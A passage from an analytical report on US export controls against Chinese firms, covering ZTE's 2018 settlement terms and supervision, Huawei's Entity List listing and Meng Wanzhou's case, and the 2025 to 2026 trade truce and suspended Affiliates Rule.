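| Civil penalty | BIS, 2017 | $361 million | ZTE paid it, and BIS credited it towards the 2018 penalty |
| Further civil penalty | BIS, 2018 | $1 billion | ZTE paid it |
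| Suspended civil penalty | BIS, 2018 | $400 million | A bank holds it for ten years |

The three penalties of 2017 total $892 million, or $1.19 billion with the $300 million that BIS suspended that year. The three BIS penalties in the table total $1.761 billion, the official size of the 2018 penalty, but ZTE had paid $361 million of that a year earlier. The 2018 settlement therefore added $1.4 billion, and adding $892 million to $1.761 billion would count the $361 million twice. ZTE has paid about $1.89 billion in all, or $2.29 billion including the $400 million that it may yet get back.

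A bank holds that $400 million in escrow. ZTE gets the money back if it keeps to the agreement for ten years. If it breaks the agreement, BIS can send the bank a copy of its decision and the bank must pay immediately. The $300 million suspended in 2017 was only a promise to pay, so to collect it BIS would have had to pursue a Chinese company, possibly one it had just put out of business. An escrow account in the United States removes that problem, and ZTE's managers have already parted with the money they stand to lose.

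### Ten years under supervision

The ban would end as soon as ZTE had paid the $1 billion and funded the escrow account. BIS also imposed a new ten-year denial order, but suspended it for a ten-year probation on the condition that ZTE kept to the rest of the agreement. If ZTE breaks a condition during that time, BIS can activate the order for ten years from the date it establishes the breach. A violation in the ninth year could therefore cut the company off from US exports until the late 2030s. ZTE gave up its right to appeal such a decision.

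ZTE also had to replace the entire boards of its parent company and of ZTE Kangxun, the subsidiary covered by the order, within 30 days. It had to dismiss everyone ranked senior vice president or higher, along with any executive responsible for the original violations or the false letters, and promise never to rehire them, unless BIS granted an exemption. The dismissals affected managers personally, which the $300 million fine would not have done. But some of those who lost their jobs may have known nothing about the violations or the letters.

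The most unusual term was a special compliance coordinator, chosen by BIS and paid by ZTE. BIS appointed Roscoe Howard, a former federal prosecutor, in August 2018. The coordinator reports equally to ZTE's chief executive, its board and BIS, and has at least six staff and access to all company personnel, records and facilities that bear on export compliance. Only BIS can remove the coordinator. ZTE may not treat the coordinator as its lawyer, which would let it keep their communications secret. It also may not offer the coordinator a job until five years after the order ends. If the coordinator finds credible evidence of a violation that ZTE hasn't reported, BIS must be told promptly.

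Nine audits cover the same matters more formally. ZTE's plea agreement already required three of them, and ZTE had completed the first in January 2018. The coordinator conducts the other six, each covering a year, after the court's monitor has finished. ZTE's chief executive and chief legal officer must certify each report under penalty of perjury, which is sensible because the company had previously lied through lawyers who did not know the truth.

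BIS also got ZTE to agree to end-use checks on its shipments. Such checks in China normally go through the commerce ministry under an understanding between the two governments. The agreement exempts checks on any ZTE transaction after 2 March 2017 from that understanding, so on paper inspectors no longer needed to wait for the ministry.

The value of the exemption is less clear. ZTE could consent to a visit, but the Chinese government controls who enters the country and what foreign officials may do there. The agreement has a similar weakness with documents, because ZTE may withhold any that Chinese law treats as state secrets, as long as it confirms that it has asked Beijing for permission to release them. During the original investigation, the Chinese government did not object when ZTE handed over its records. If it became less accommodating, the coordinator could lose access to much of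 the information, and BIS would have to decide whether to punish ZTE for its government's refusal.

### How much the trade talks mattered

Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross defended the deal as the strictest BIS had ever obtained. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche of $1.4 Billion*, he cited "three interlocking elements": the suspended ban, the escrow account and the compliance team. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Signs New Agreement with ZTE Lifting Denial Order in Exchange* (2018) takes a similar view, describing the penalty as the largest BIS had imposed on a non-American company and treating the case as a sign of how powerful denial orders are.

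Another argument for the deal is that a ban that destroyed ZTE would also have ended American influence over it. ZTE's engineers and customers would have gone elsewhere, mostly to other Chinese firms, where BIS had no coordinator and no right to see the books. ZTE's American suppliers would have lost its business. Bankruptcy would also have been a drastic penalty for lying about reprimands and bonuses, even for a firm with ZTE's history.

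Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, complained that a president who had "roared like a lion is governing like a lamb" towards China. Meyer (2018) reports in *China's ZTE Has Reportedly Struck a Preliminary Rescue Deal With the U.S.* that Trump's eagerness to save ZTE surprised many in Congress. The critics' best evidence is that Commerce had presented the ban in April as having nothing to do with trade, but Trump tied its removal to trade negotiations less than a month later. After that, any foreign government would have reason to doubt the same assurance in another case.

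BIS's reasoning in April also weakens Ross's defence. If paying $892 million had not made ZTE honest, it is hard to see why paying $1 billion more would. The defence therefore has to rest mainly on the supervision, but ZTE was already under supervision when it sent the false letter of July 2017. In a statement carried by TelecomTV, the company said it had spent more than $50 million on export compliance in 2017 and handed over more than 132,000 pages of documents. The lie came out because BIS asked a specific question about pay. Still, a coordinator who answers to BIS and can look at anything related to compliance is better placed to ask such questions than a BIS official in Washington.

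BIS might have settled without Trump. After activating the ban, it let ZTE make a further submission about the false letters, so the case was not completely closed. But Trump announced that he had ordered a rescue before there was any settlement, and the two sides signed one within four weeks. It seems very likely that his order was the reason for the speed, and probably for the deal itself.

By the four tests in the previous section, the ZTE deal was still mostly a penalty settlement. BIS had imposed the ban because ZTE lied, and the terms dealt with ZTE's conduct. ZTE paid, though part of the cost fell on the Chinese state because a state-owned company held 30% of the shares. Only the test of who decided points clearly towards a political exchange. The deal therefore differs from the delisting of the police laboratory, which cost the laboratory nothing.

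It is also unclear what Beijing gave in return. China dropped an anti-dumping investigation into American sorghum on 18 May, five days after Trump's first message, which may have been a thank-you. But American tariffs on $34 billion of Chinese goods took effect on 6 July, and China retaliated the same day, a week before BIS lifted the ban. Later that month the American chipmaker Qualcomm abandoned its purchase of a Dutch rival, NXP, because Chinese regulators had not approved it. If Trump released ZTE to get a trade deal, he gave up more than he got. The events better fit a favour with no agreed return, which is arguably a worse precedent because the next government to ask for one would not know what to offer.

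### The Senate tries to restore the ban

Senators from both parties responded on 7 June, the day Ross announced the agreement, by proposing an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment would have barred the executive from easing existing civil penalties, including denial orders, and would have applied retroactively. The Senate passed the bill with the amendment on 18 June, by 85 votes to 10.

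The House of Representatives had already passed its own version, which did not restore the ban and only stopped federal agencies from buying equipment made by ZTE and Huawei. The White House lobbied against the Senate's clause, and in July the negotiators reconciling the two bills dropped it and kept a restriction on federal purchases. BIS had by then lifted the ban, so restoring it would have meant shutting down a company that had just paid $1.4 billion to reopen. Probably few Republicans wanted to hold up the defence budget for that. Trump signed the bill in August.

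The restriction that survived is less severe than a denial order but much harder to trade away, because only Congress can repeal the statute that contains it. The US telecoms regulator has since gone further by banning imports of some Chinese equipment. In June 2026 it extended the ban to older ZTE and Huawei models, according to *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech to cover legacy gear* (Deng, 2026). ZTE regained its American suppliers in 2018, but it can no longer sell much of its equipment in the United States.

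### ZTE since 2018

Ed Kinkeade, the federal judge in Texas who oversaw ZTE's guilty plea, was less forgiving than Trump. In October 2018 he found that the false statements had also violated ZTE's criminal probation, and extended it by two years, to March 2022. Shortly before it expired, prosecutors alleged another breach. A former ZTE research director was accused of conspiring to bring Chinese researchers to the United States on fraudulently obtained visas to work for the company. Kinkeade held that ZTE had violated its probation again, but imposed no further penalty and let the probation end.

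In December 2025 Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that ZTE might pay more than $1 billion, and possibly $2 billion or more, to settle allegations that it had bribed foreign officials for telecoms contracts in South America and elsewhere. ZTE confirmed it was in talks with the Justice Department, according to Caixin's *ZTE Faces Renewed U.S. Scrutiny Over Alleged Venezuela Bribery* (2025), and said it did not tolerate corruption. Commerce was examining the same facts to see whether ZTE had broken the 2018 agreement. A breach could bring back the ban.

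Bribing a foreign official is not in itself an export violation, so Commerce would probably have to rely on another condition of the agreement, that ZTE comply with its 2017 plea deal and criminal sentence. One of Reuters' sources said that the latest known act of bribery took place in 2018, the same year as the new agreement. Only a bribe paid after the agreement took effect would be evidence of how ZTE behaved under it.

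No outcome appears to have become public since. ZTE's *2025 Annual Results Announcement* (2026), published in March, reports renewed revenue growth, pressure on profits, and no litigation in 2025 that stock exchange rules would class as material.

Meanwhile BIS has let ZTE buy some of the best American AI chips on sale in China. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 chip case by case, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). By July, ZTE Kangxun, one of the two companies that BIS banned in 2018, had permission to buy H200s, according to Reuters' *ZTE among Chinese firms licensed to purchase Nvidia's H200 chips documents show*. The head of BIS told Congress that month that "very few" H200s had reached China, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has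 begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips to China*, so ZTE may not have gained much from the permission yet.

### What ZTE's behaviour says about deterrence

A low chance of being caught, and managers who did not expect to face consequences for the company's violations, explain ZTE's behaviour better than an expectation of rescue. ZTE sold to Iran, destroyed evidence and wrote both false letters before Trump stepped in, and there had been no earlier rescue on that scale. ZTE might have concluded that American bans were mild after it was put on the Entity List in 2016, because temporary licences let its suppliers keep selling to it. But in March 2018 it told BIS that a denial order would effectively destroy it. Even though ZTE was pleading for leniency, this suggests that it understood how severe the penalty was and lied anyway.

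The case is also decent evidence that ZTE responded when a cut-off was in force or close, though a suspended ban had not made it truthful. It began to correct its story within weeks of the 2016 listing. It sent the missing reprimands after BIS asked about them, and by June 2018 it was trying to recover bonuses from people who had left the company. After two months of the ban it accepted terms that few companies would consider, including an American-appointed official in its headquarters for a decade.

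ZTE's conduct since then is much harder to interpret. No export violation by the company after June 2018 has become public. The threat of a second ban may have deterred it, or the coordinator, the new managers or the sight of Huawei's troubles from 2019 onwards may have made the difference. There may also have been violations that nobody has found, although the coordinator's access makes those less likely than before. Outsiders cannot check, because the coordinator reports to BIS and ZTE. They also cannot compare ZTE with a similar company that served the full seven-year ban, because there isn't one.

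ZTE's record cannot show whether the rescue encouraged other firms. Those firms saw that a president could lift a denial order within months, but also that ZTE still paid $1.4 billion. The effect on them depends on what they expected beforehand, which cannot be inferred from ZTE's own behaviour.

The bribery inquiry may provide a clearer test. The 2018 agreement runs until June 2028, and Commerce has more to take from ZTE than it had in 2018, namely the escrow money and any chip licences, which BIS may revoke if the company breaks its probation. But Reuters' sources also said that a settlement would need Chinese government approval. Officials in Washington would therefore decide whether to reimpose ZTE's ban while negotiating with Beijing over other issues, much as they did in May 2018.

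## Huawei: a listing discussed in trade talks and kept

Trump got ZTE back into business within two months of promising to. Through much of 2019 he talked about doing something similar for Huawei, a far larger Chinese company and the world's biggest supplier of wireless network equipment. But Huawei has remained on the Entity List since BIS added it in May 2019. While keeping Huawei listed, the US government gave its suppliers a good deal of relief through licences, and American prosecutors let the company's finance chief go home.

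### An arrest on the day of a truce

On 1 December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer and the daughter of its founder, at Vancouver airport. American prosecutors wanted Canada to extradite her for allegedly misleading the bank HSBC about Skycom, a company through which Huawei did business in Iran. As Global News reported, Trump and Xi declared a 90-day truce in their trade war the same day.

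At first both governments stressed that the case had nothing to do with trade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump comments upend US approach to Huawei, trade talks* (2018). Then, on 11 December, Trump told Reuters that if it would help secure a trade deal, "I would certainly intervene if I thought it was necessary". The day before, China had detained two Canadians, the former diplomat Michael Kovrig and the businessman Michael Spavor, on suspicion of endangering national security. Beijing denied it was retaliating.

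Trump did not follow up his remark in public, but Meng's lawyers used it in court. They argued that he had turned their client into a bargaining chip, and that extraditing her would therefore abuse the legal process. Canada's ambassador to China, John McCallum, told reporters in January 2019 that this was one of Meng's good arguments, and lost his job within days. The case ended before the Canadian judge ruled on the point.

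### From indictment to listing

In January 2019 the US Justice Department announced charges against Huawei and its associates for "nearly two dozen alleged crimes", according to a statement reproduced by the USC US-China Institute. BIS did not list the company then. Trade talks broke down in early May, Trump raised tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods on 10 May, and the listing took effect on 16 May.

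The docket number on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) begins with 190513, which suggests that officials were processing the rule by 13 May, three days after the tariff increase. They had known about the alleged crimes since January at the latest. They may therefore have held back the listing because of the talks and gone ahead when the talks collapsed, but the dates are only circumstantial evidence.

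The security case for the listing did not depend on the talks, however. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) found reasonable cause to believe that Huawei had been involved in activities contrary to American interests, and listed 68 of its foreign affiliates because they posed a significant risk of involvement in such activities. Officials would presume that licence applications should be denied, as EY's *Huawei and affiliates added to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Entity* (2019) explains, although goods already in transit could still arrive.

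Within days, BIS softened the listing by issuing a temporary general licence, which lets anyone make certain kinds of sale without applying for permission. The licence allowed companies to maintain existing Huawei networks, update software on existing phones, tell Huawei about security flaws and work with it on technical standards. It did not let Huawei buy chips for new products. It mainly helped Huawei's customers, among them small American phone companies that had built rural networks with Huawei equipment. BIS first issued the licence for 90 days and kept renewing it until August 2020.

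### Osaka and the deal that left Huawei out

A week after the listing, Trump called Huawei "very dangerous" and, in the same remarks, said he could imagine including it in a trade deal. A critic could fairly object that if Huawei threatened national security, Chinese purchases of soybeans would not make it safer. Trump might have answered that a large enough gain elsewhere can justify accepting some danger, but he didn't explain what the gain would be.

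Trump met Xi in Osaka on 29 June 2019, after The Wall Street Journal had reported that Xi would insist on an end to the restrictions on Huawei. Trump agreed to resume trade talks and hold off on new tariffs, and announced that American companies could sell to Huawei equipment that posed no great national security problem. He said China would buy large amounts of American farm produce. He put off deciding on the listing itself until the end of the negotiations.

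Officials narrowed the offer as soon as they began to carry it out. Larry Kudlow, Trump's economic adviser, said the next day that it was not a general amnesty. Within days, Reuters reported that a senior enforcement official at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told staff to keep treating Huawei as a blacklisted company. Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, then confirmed that Huawei would stay on the list and that officials would still presume licence applications should be denied, but would issue licences where they saw no threat to national security. In August, less than two months after Osaka, BIS added 46 more Huawei affiliates to the list.

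Trump signed the first part of his trade agreement with China on 15 January 2020. China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years, and the United States reduced some tariffs. The agreement did not address Huawei, which Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said belonged to a separate dialogue on national security. A month later, prosecutors added charges of racketeering conspiracy and conspiracy to steal trade secrets in a 16-count indictment, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Telecommunications Conglomerate Huawei and Subsidiaries Charged in Racketeering Conspiracy*.

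BIS then made the listing much more severe. In May 2020 it extended its controls to chips that Huawei designed and foreign factories made with American equipment. The main target was TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of Huawei's best chips. Huawei could still buy standard chips designed by other companies, so in August BIS extended the rule to those too and added 38 more Huawei affiliates to the listing. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September.

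### Relief through licences

Officials could keep Huawei on the list and still let it buy American goods by granting licences to its suppliers. This suited an administration that had promised relief but did not want to withdraw its security judgment. American law keeps most licensing information confidential, so outsiders learned about the decisions mainly from leaks and Congress.

The relief came slowly at first. By November 2019, nearly five months after Osaka, Commerce had received about 300 applications, according to Reuters. It had decided roughly half of them and approved about half of those.

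A year later BIS was approving very large sales to Huawei, at least on paper. Documents released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee show that between 9 November 2020 and 20 April 2021 BIS approved 113 licences for sales to Huawei, worth about $61 billion. It approved 69% of the applications it dealt with and refused the rest or returned them without a decision. The approvals followed a change in August 2020, when BIS began to judge applications case by case if the goods could support only 4G or older networks.

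The $61 billion must overstate what suppliers expected to ship in half a year, since Huawei bought only about $11 billion of goods from American suppliers in all of 2018. A licence typically lasts four years and sets an upper limit, and several suppliers may apply to fill the same order. The number of licences is probably a better guide to how permissive officials were than the dollar total.

It is also doubtful that China obtained those licences by bargaining. The period begins ten months after the trade agreement and runs through the transition from Trump to Joe Biden, when the two governments were negotiating very little. A simpler explanation is pressure from American chipmakers, which argued that they needed the revenue to pay for research and would lose the business to foreign competitors if they could not sell Huawei ordinary chips. The promise of licences at Osaka was part of a political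 exchange, but most of the later approvals look like ordinary licensing under commercial pressure.

Officials could also revoke the licences they had granted. In its last days in January 2021, the Trump administration told several suppliers that it would revoke licences. The Biden administration largely stopped issuing new ones in early 2023. In 2024 it revoked eight more licences, including some held by Intel and Qualcomm, after Huawei released a laptop with an Intel processor.

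### Meng goes home

On 24 September 2021 Meng reached a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors put the charges on hold and agreed to drop them if she kept to its terms. She pleaded not guilty and paid no fine, but admitted in an agreed statement that she had misled HSBC. The United States withdrew its extradition request, and Meng flew home that day. Kovrig and Spavor left China within hours. Prosecutors later dismissed the charges against Meng.

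The White House denied any link. Its press secretary, Jen Psaki, said the Justice Department had made its decision independently, but acknowledged that Biden and Xi had each raised the cases in a phone call two weeks earlier. China's foreign ministry also denied an exchange. It said the two Canadians had obtained bail on medical grounds, whereas Meng was the victim of political persecution. Canada had always maintained that the courts should decide Meng's case and that China had detained its citizens arbitrarily.

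Few people believed the denials, and *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026) calls the releases a prisoner swap. A Chinese court had sentenced Spavor to 11 years for spying only a month before. In June 2020, a Chinese spokesman had said that if Canada ended the extradition, this could make room for a solution for the two men. Both were released on bail, officially because they were ill, on the day Meng went free, and the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence.

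The agreement gave prosecutors an admission in a case that, partly because of Trump's remark, they could have lost in the Canadian courts. It therefore has some features of a settlement, and the Justice Department may have been willing to sign it on its merits. But Beijing almost certainly made the Canadians' release conditional on it.

The Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, had refused in 2020 to end the extradition in return for the two men's release. He argued that if China found arrests an effective way to pressure Canada, every Canadian who travelled to China would be in danger. The agreement spared his government that decision, but the danger remained because China had still seen detentions followed by the result it wanted.

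Huawei's listing did not change. In July 2021 Chinese diplomats gave the American deputy secretary of state a list of demands that included dropping the extradition and ending the "suppression" of Chinese companies. The United States dropped the extradition within two months. Giving up the prosecution of an individual is easier than removing a listing because it frees one person and leaves the technology controls in place.

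### The Ascend guidance of May 2025

By 2025 American officials were more worried about Huawei's Ascend AI chips than about its phones. On 13 May, the day after American and Chinese negotiators in Geneva announced that they would cut tariffs, BIS issued guidance on the chips. It reasoned that Huawei had probably designed them with American software or had them made on American equipment. If so, producing them had probably violated the 2020 rules, and American law forbids knowingly dealing in goods produced through an export violation.

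The accompanying press release went further and said that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls. On its face, this covered a Chinese company using Chinese chips in a data centre in China. BIS soon replaced the sentence with a warning about the risks of using such chips. China's commerce ministry acknowledged the change on 19 May, but complained that the measure was still discriminatory and undermined what the two sides had agreed in Geneva. Two days later, the ministry threatened legal action against anyone who helped carry out the measure.

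The ministry was right that little had changed. BIS had reworded its press release, but the guidance still named three Ascend models and warned of penalties, so the legal position of Ascend buyers was the same as before. The new wording may have been a small concession to protect the Geneva truce. It may also have been a correction, since the first version went further than the guidance.

### Convicted during a truce

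The criminal case has continued through several rounds of negotiation. In July 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss it and set a trial for May 2026, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rejects bid to dismiss criminal charges against Huawei* (2025). The trial began on 9 September 2026. Huawei's lawyer told the jury that prosecutors had built their case on bad behaviour by a few of the company's roughly 200,000 employees, according to Neumeister's *Racketeering conspiracy trial against Chinese tech giant Huawei begins in New York* (2026).

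On 24 November the jury convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts. The crimes included violating sanctions on Iran, lying to banks, laundering money and conspiring to steal trade secrets, and the jury also found three subsidiaries guilty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026). It acquitted Huawei of racketeering conspiracy, the most serious charge, and of conspiring to obstruct justice. Huawei plans to appeal. The judge will sentence Huawei in September 2027, and Sisak and Neumeister say the penalties could reach billions of dollars.

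Trump met Xi in Shenzhen during Huawei's trial, but prosecutors continued the case. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Beijing Slams US for 'Suppressing' Chinese Firms After Huawei Conviction* (2026) reports that Beijing accused the United States of "suppressing" Chinese companies.

The conviction may give the two governments more to bargain over. BIS could probably now add a denial order to the listing, since it can deny export privileges to those convicted of certain crimes, including sanctions violations. Prosecutors could negotiate a settlement during the appeal. Trump could also pardon the company, as he pardoned the firm behind the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX in March 2025. Any of these would be easier to trade than the listing, because none requires a unanimous committee vote.

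### Was the listing ever for sale?

Huawei's listing has lasted more than seven years under two presidents. It stayed in place through Trump's offers and the major trade agreement of January 2020, and BIS made it stricter within months of that agreement. This suggests that officials meant what they said about national security. The agreement is probably the best evidence, because Trump got a deal he badly wanted without delisting Huawei.

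But China may have been willing to sign without a delisting because Huawei could still buy from American suppliers. Huawei reported buying $18.7 billion of goods from them in 2019, far more than in the year before its listing. Suppliers could still ship many products from factories outside the United States, and Huawei was stockpiling. Delisting was therefore worth much less to China in January 2020 than it would have been that September, after BIS had cut Huawei off from TSMC. By then, relations had deteriorated over the pandemic, and there were no serious trade talks in which China could ask for delisting.

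China may never have offered major concessions for Huawei's removal while an American president was eager for a deal. Huawei may therefore have stayed listed for seven years because the United States refused to trade the listing away, or only because China never offered enough. Its continued listing is also weaker evidence of the executive's judgment after December 2019, when Congress restricted its removal.

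The opposite interpretation is that Trump taught Beijing that the listing was negotiable. He gave it reason to think so by offering to intervene for Meng, saying that Huawei could be part of a deal, and postponing the question of its listing to the end of the talks. John Bolton, then his national security adviser, later wrote that Trump had also offered to reverse the prosecution of Huawei if that would help. Chinese officials had watched him rescue ZTE a year earlier, so they had no reason to dismiss any of this as empty talk.

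But Chinese officials also saw what followed Trump's offers. After Osaka, they got a few licences, 46 more listings and then a much stricter rule. A sensible official in Beijing might have concluded that Trump would discuss anything, but that his promises on Huawei did not justify buying many soybeans. China lost nothing by asking, so its continued demands are weak evidence that it expected to succeed.

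American officials bargained over how strictly to apply Huawei's listing, and probably over Meng, but kept the listing itself. Both interpretations miss this distinction because they treat the restrictions as a single thing that was either negotiable or not. Beijing could reasonably have learned that concessions might win Huawei some relief but not its removal from the list. It could also have learned that Washington would withdraw that relief when it liked, which would make Beijing less willing to offer concessions the next time.

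### What Huawei did meanwhile

Huawei prepared to operate under the listing without waiting for a deal. It had been designing its own chips since the early 1990s, and the day after the listing took effect, the head of its chip subsidiary told staff that the backup products they had spent years preparing would now go into use. ZTE's near-collapse in 2018 had been a further warning. Huawei's inventories grew by 73% in 2019, to 167 billion yuan, as it stockpiled components.

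Huawei's stockpiles would eventually run out, so it also replaced what it could no longer buy. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2023 that the company had found Chinese substitutes for more than 13,000 parts and redesigned 4,000 circuit boards within three years. It wrote its own phone operating system to replace Google's Android. In late 2020 it sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, which could then buy American parts again because it no longer belonged to a listed company. In August 2023, during Gina Raimondo's visit to Beijing, Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China by SMIC.

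Huawei also got around the controls. In 2024, researchers who took apart one of its Ascend processors found silicon made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier. TSMC had apparently made it for another Chinese firm, Sophgo, which denied working with Huawei. A later CSIS analysis put the number of these TSMC-made dies at more than two million. Huawei's progress in AI chips therefore relied partly on foreign factories as well as its own engineers.

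Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, from 891 billion yuan to 637 billion, mostly because sanctions kept it from getting chips for its phones. By 2025 it had recovered to 881 billion, according to *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial* (Ganglani, 2026). Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told Ganglani that Huawei had still managed to "grow and develop remarkably" under sanctions. That is a fair description of its engineering, but its revenue in 2025 was still slightly lower than in 2020. Huawei also can't make enough AI chips to meet demand in China, as one of its chairmen, Eric Xu, admitted in September 2026.

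Ren said in early 2021 that Huawei was extremely unlikely to get off the list. A company that expects to stay listed has reason to invest in substitutes even if they are expensive and not very good. Suppose that replacing American technology costs $20 billion and saves $50 billion if the restrictions last. The investment pays if the company thinks there is more than a 40% chance that they will. A firm that expects its government to negotiate its release might put the chance at 30% and wait. Talk of a deal could therefore have slowed Huawei's investment, but there is no sign that it did.

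Huawei might have done much the same even if it had seemed likely to be removed from the list. It began designing chips long before the listing, the Chinese government wanted domestic suppliers anyway, and any company that had lost its main chipmaker would want a second source. Hope of removal could more easily have changed how fast Huawei moved than what it was trying to do.

The lack of any prospect of release probably matters more for Huawei's willingness to cooperate with American officials. ZTE let BIS put a compliance coordinator in its headquarters because doing so would get its suppliers back. Huawei has had no comparable offer, and accepting a supervisor would be a large concession for a company that expects to remain on the list whatever it does. BIS has kept advanced technology from Huawei for longer than it did from ZTE, but it knows much less about what happens inside Huawei.

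## The US–China truce of 2025 and 2026: a rule suspended and listings withheld

Huawei stayed on the Entity List while officials bargained over how strictly to treat it. In 2025 and 2026 the bargaining covered much more than one company. Washington suspended a rule that restricted the subsidiaries of every listed company and, according to Reuters, held back more than 100 new listings that a committee had approved.

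### From Geneva to Madrid

In May 2025 the United States and China agreed in Geneva to cut their tariffs for 90 days, after rates had reached 145% on Chinese goods and 125% on American ones. China also promised to suspend or remove the other countermeasures it had taken since 2 April. Within weeks each government was accusing the other of breaking the deal. Washington complained that China was slow to license exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and many other products, while Beijing objected to the American guidance on Huawei's chips.

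The United States then stopped sales of chip-design software to China, suspended licences for parts that Chinese aircraft makers needed, and moved to revoke Chinese students' visas. BIS restricted the software through letters to the main suppliers rather than a public rule, so it could lift the restriction with new letters, as it did in early July after talks in London in June. Larkin recounts in *Escalate or Stabilize?* that Washington also reinstated the suspended licences and began to process licences for Nvidia's H20, an AI chip it had restricted in April. China promised to license rare earths for American companies faster. Companies on both sides still complained of delays.

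Both governments then held back for the summer. BIS added fewer firms to the Entity List and, according to Larkin, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, put off a planned rule on the subsidiaries of listed firms. On 12 September it added 23 Chinese companies, two days before another round of talks in Madrid. China responded the next day by opening an anti-dumping investigation into American analogue chips and a separate investigation into American discrimination against its chip industry. The Madrid talks went ahead anyway and produced a framework for the sale of TikTok's American business.

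### The 50% test

On 29 September BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which it had earlier put off. Until then a listing had covered the named company and its branches, but not subsidiaries that were separate legal entities. BIS argued in the Federal Register (2025) that listed firms could exploit this by setting up new companies abroad, which it then had to keep adding to the list one at a time through new rules. The Affiliates Rule extended listings to companies at least 50% owned by listed firms, the same threshold that the US Treasury had long used for its financial sanctions.

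The test follows ownership down a chain, and it adds together the stakes of different restricted owners. Suppose that BIS has listed Cedar, a Chinese chipmaker with interests in three unlisted companies:

| Company | Owners that count | Cedar's economic share | Restricted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazel | Cedar, 60% | 60% | Yes, because Cedar owns at least half |
| Maple | Hazel, 50% | 30% | Yes, because Hazel is itself restricted |
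| Rowan | Maple, 40%, and Cedar, 15% | 27% | Yes, because the two stakes add up to 55% |

Cedar would receive only 27% of Rowan's dividends, but an American supplier would need a licence to sell Rowan anything that it needed a licence to sell Cedar. If Hazel sold 1% of Maple to an outsider, its stake would fall to 49% and Maple would no longer be restricted. Maple's 40% of Rowan would then stop counting, leaving only Cedar's 15%, so Rowan would no longer be restricted either. BIS anticipated such sales. It told exporters to treat a large minority stake as a warning sign and investigate further, and it reserved the right to list such companies by name.

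The rule made exporters responsible for tracing their customers' owners. An exporter that shipped to Rowan without a licence would be liable even if it had not known who owned Rowan. If an exporter did not know what share of a customer belonged to listed firms, it had to find out, find an applicable exception or apply for a licence.

BIS eased the rule's introduction with a temporary general licence that ran until 28 November. The licence allowed many sales to affiliates in allied countries and to certain joint ventures with American or allied companies, according to *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* by Egan, Fisch and colleagues. An affiliate could also ask BIS to exempt it from the rule.

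### China's answer, and Busan

On 8 October BIS added another 29 entries to the Entity List, 19 of them under China, according to its *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). The next day China announced its broadest controls yet on rare earths. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export some products made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value. China would review applications case by case when the materials were for the most advanced chips or for AI with military uses. It would normally refuse licences to companies on its own control lists and to firms at least 50% owned by those companies, clearly echoing the Affiliates Rule.

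China's commerce ministry blamed the United States, saying it had introduced a string of restrictions in the weeks since the Madrid talks. American officials answered that China must have been preparing such an elaborate system for much longer. Both accounts could be true, since China had probably drafted the controls in advance and timed the announcement as a response to the Affiliates Rule. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff and controls on "critical software" from 1 November.

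Negotiators settled the outline of a truce in Kuala Lumpur in late October, and Trump and Xi confirmed it in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended the October controls for a year and agreed to buy American soybeans, and the United States lowered a tariff and suspended the Affiliates Rule. Both suspended measures had expanded earlier controls, which stayed in place. BIS kept the Entity List, and China still required licences for the seven rare earths it had restricted in April.

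What China gave in return for the suspension had nothing to do with diversion through subsidiaries, so this was a political exchange. It is harder to say whether the Affiliates Rule was a bargaining chip in the strict sense. BIS had wanted a rule like it before the autumn talks, and gave a detailed security case for it that did not mention trade. If leverage had been the whole purpose, BIS could have exempted affiliates of Russian and Iranian companies from the start, or limited the suspension to affiliates of Chinese ones, but it did neither. Egan and colleagues point out that the suspension also freed the affiliates of listed firms that had no connection with China. The concession therefore did more harm to American security than a deal with Beijing required, although a rule that singled out one country would have been harder to present as neutral.

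The rule may still have been worth less than its reach suggests. When BIS suspended it, the agency estimated that it would receive only 245 fewer licence applications over the year. Few sales may have been at stake, or exporters may have been giving up on customers with listed owners rather than applying for licences that BIS would probably refuse, in which case the estimate leaves out most of the rule's effect.

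### A suspension with an end date

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the Affiliates Rule rather than repealing it. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) removed the rule from the regulations on 10 November 2025 and scheduled it to return on 10 November 2026 without further action.

After a repeal, officials who wanted the rule back would have had to draft a new one, get other departments to agree to it and take the blame for breaking the truce. With a stay (a temporary suspension), officials who want to keep the truce must act to stop the rule from returning, and Beijing has a reason to keep cooperating until they do. The suspended rule also still has some effect on companies, which a repeal would have ended. A manufacturer choosing a supplier for the next five years should probably assume that the rule will return, and might avoid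 a firm that is half owned by a listed one even while dealing with it is legal.

The rule returns on a fixed date in November unless BIS extends the stay, even if China keeps every promise. Lawyers at Paul Weiss wrote that it would "snap back", but a broken promise would not trigger its return. If China had stopped licensing rare earths in March 2026, BIS would have needed a new decision to end the stay early. Because the stay expires, Washington can ask for something in return for each extension, and China can never fulfill its side of the bargain once and for all.

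### Nexperia

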